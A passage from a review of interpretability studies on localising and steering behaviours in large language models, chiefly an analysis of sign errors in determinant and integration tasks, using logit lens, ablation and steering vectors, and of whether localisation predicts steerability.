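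The researchers also used the forecasts to choose an intervention strength, or no intervention, for 100 new records. Compared with using one fixed strength, this cut damage to related facts from 6.0% to 1.8% of cases when suppressing an answer, and it took about 2.5 trials per case instead of 26. Compared with doing nothing, the gain was small for suppression and not statistically clear for enhancement. None of this reliably corrected the models when they wrote freely. The same signals were also poor predictors of the results of ROME edits, which fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the best place to intervene depends on the method.

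### Stamps, amplifiers and wrong signs

Agarwal and colleagues studied sign errors, in which a model gets a single token wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B calculated one determinant (a number computed from a grid of numbers), it wrote a minus where the method required a plus. It did the remaining arithmetic correctly but answered 323 instead of 83. The researchers collected these errors, along with correct solutions, from five models on two tasks, 4×4 determinants and integration by parts.

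They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and used the logit lens to compute the lead at each layer (the written sign's logit minus the other sign's). In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. They then used direct logit attribution to find the MLP blocks that pushed hardest towards the written sign, such as those in layers 77 and 79 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

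Agarwal and colleagues sort these layers into two types. A stamp pushes towards the same sign whatever the model writes, while an amplifier supports whichever sign the model is about to write. When Qwen got determinants wrong, layer 75 added 1.74 to the written sign's lead if that sign was minus and subtracted 0.72 if it was plus, so it favoured minus both times. In Llama, layer 79 acted as an amplifier, adding 1.13 when the model wrote minus and 2.99 when it wrote plus. Every stamp they found among the main layers favoured minus. They suggest that models learn this habit from written mathematics, which marks negative results but usually leaves positive ones unmarked.

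A layer's type sometimes varied with the task and with whether the answer was correct. Layer 58 of Gemma-3-27B acted as a stamp in wrong determinants, but as an amplifier in correct determinants and in both wrong and correct integrations by parts.

Ablation showed that several layers contribute to the sign. For Qwen's determinants, ablating the strongest single layer lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.46, and ablating five layers together lowered it by 2.52, compared with an average of 0.42 for random sets of five. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as redundancy with self-repair. But if the effects simply add, five layers with effects of up to 0.46 each could lower the lead by as much as 2.30, which is most of the drop. The result is therefore better evidence that the layers each contribute to the sign than that they compensate for one another.

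For steering, the researchers built a sign direction d from the unembedding vector for minus minus the one for plus, adjusted for the final normalisation and scaled to length 1. At two late layers, they changed what the MLP block wrote:

new write = write − α(write · d)d

If a block writes 2 in the minus direction, setting α to 1 reduces this to 0, and setting it to 3 turns it into −4. Averaged over all the cases they steered at α = 3, the results were as follows, with determinants first and integration by parts second where there are two figures:

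| Model | Errors with a late peak | Average fall in lead, determinants | Wrong minus signs flipped | Correct minus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72%, 70% | 6.2 | 39%, 54% | 59%, 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95%, 95% | 0.7 | 34%, 76% | 63%, 75% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97%, 100% | 8.8 | 3%, 4% | 1%, 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94%, 97% | 4.5 | 35%, 81% | 95%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80%, 100% | 7.8 | 28%, 37% | 42%, 0% |

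On new cases alone, the share of wrong signs flipped ranged from 4% to 93%. Random directions of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 cases, so the effect depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the model.

Steering changed whether the model wrote a minus sign but did not make it more accurate. In Llama's determinants, it flipped 42 of 121 wrong minus signs but also 131 of 138 correct ones. Replacing a layer's output on errors with its average output on correct answers fixed almost none of the errors.

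### Whether the sign errors separate location from control

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that localisation does not imply steerability. Their main example is Phi-4, which was both the best localised model and the least steerable. They had predicted this, and it held on new data. The gap between Phi-4 and the others is too large to be chance. The 93% figure is less certain because it represents 13 of 14 cases, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 99%. The next-highest figure on new data was 70%.

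The evidence is weaker on whether localisation predicts steerability in general, because localisation barely varied. All ten combinations of model and task had late peaks in at least 70% of errors. The share of errors with late peaks and the share of signs flipped have a rank correlation of about −0.26, but ten points are too few to distinguish this from zero. Late peaks are also expected from a logit lens. The same models usually peaked late on simple subtractions they got right, and Billa's lens accuracy stayed at zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers in every architecture tested. Late peaks may therefore reflect how models produce almost any next token.

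Phi-4 is the best localised model only when localisation is measured by the depth of the peak. It is the least localised when measured by which layers write the sign, because the contributions are spread over about 15 late layers. Ablating its five chosen layers lowered the lead on determinants by 0.19, while ablating random sets of five lowered it by an average of 2.70. By the second measure, Phi-4 fits the usual expectation that a behaviour spread over many layers is hard to change by intervening on two of them.

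Even so, steering at those two layers moved Phi-4's lead on determinants by 8.8 logits, more than in any other model. It rarely flipped the sign because the median lead was 17.8. In Mistral-Small, the lead fell by only 0.7 on average, but 34% of signs flipped. More than half of Mistral's determinant errors had a final lead below 2 or favoured the other sign, compared with 6% of Phi-4's. Phi-4 is therefore the most steerable model on this task if steerability means how far the output moves, but the least steerable if it means how often the answer changes.

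The type of layer doesn't explain the results well either. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. But Llama, their clearest amplifier, had the highest share of flipped signs on integration by parts, and Qwen, their clearest stamp, had one of the lowest outside Phi-4.

The effect of the subtraction did depend on the layer. When the researchers applied it to one layer at a time at α = 2, it lowered Llama's lead on determinants by 1.83 at layer 79 and by 0.02 at layer 50, a control layer. This does not quite test where steering works, because the formula scales the change to what each layer writes. At α = 2, a layer that writes 0.1 in the minus direction changes by 0.2, while one that writes 2 changes by 4. The control results show that removing or reversing those layers' own contribution has little effect, but a vector of fixed length might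 still have worked there.

### What each study measured

The three studies are compatible once one separates their measures of localisation and their measures of success:

| Study | Measure of localisation | Where it varied | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | Whether the unembedding can read the answer from the residual state | Across concepts and all layers | Rise in one token's probability |
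| *Predictive Memory Localization* | Mainly whether two sets of statements separate | Across records, at two layers per model | Change in margin beyond what random vectors cause |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The depth where the sign's lead peaks, and which layers write it | Little for depth, more for writing | Whether the sign flips |

Billa's measure was the most likely to predict where steering works because it resembles the intervention. It uses the unembedding to read the answer, and the unembedding also converts a steering vector added at a late layer into logits. The families also ranged from concepts the model never named to ones it named often. Separability is less directly related to the outcome, since two sets of states can differ in a direction that doesn't affect the output. A researcher who knows where the model writes the answer knows which contributions to remove, but not how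 strongly the rest of the model supports the same answer.

Agarwal and colleagues' sign direction was output-aligned by construction, so Billa's principle predicts that it should move the lead, as it did in Phi-4. Whether it changes the answer also depends on the starting margin. As a rough guide,

dose needed ≈ starting margin / change in margin per unit of dose

In Phi-4's determinants, a dose of 3 lowered the lead by 8.8, so overcoming a lead of 17.8 would take a dose of about 6 if the response stayed linear. Tests with larger doses at layer 37 alone are consistent with this. When the lead fell by an average of 5.6, none of the 57 cases flipped, while 3 flipped at 9.5 and 12 at 15.0. Billa reached a similar conclusion about tokens that are already likely, which have little room to rise, and recommends checking the target's starting probability as well as lens accuracy.

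Steering with a small test dose directly estimates the change in the margin per unit of dose, and an unmodified run gives the starting margin. When the target is a single token, lens accuracy can suggest which layers to test. None of the three studies compared these measures for the same vectors at every layer, so it is unknown whether output alignment would improve a forecast that already includes the response to a small dose.
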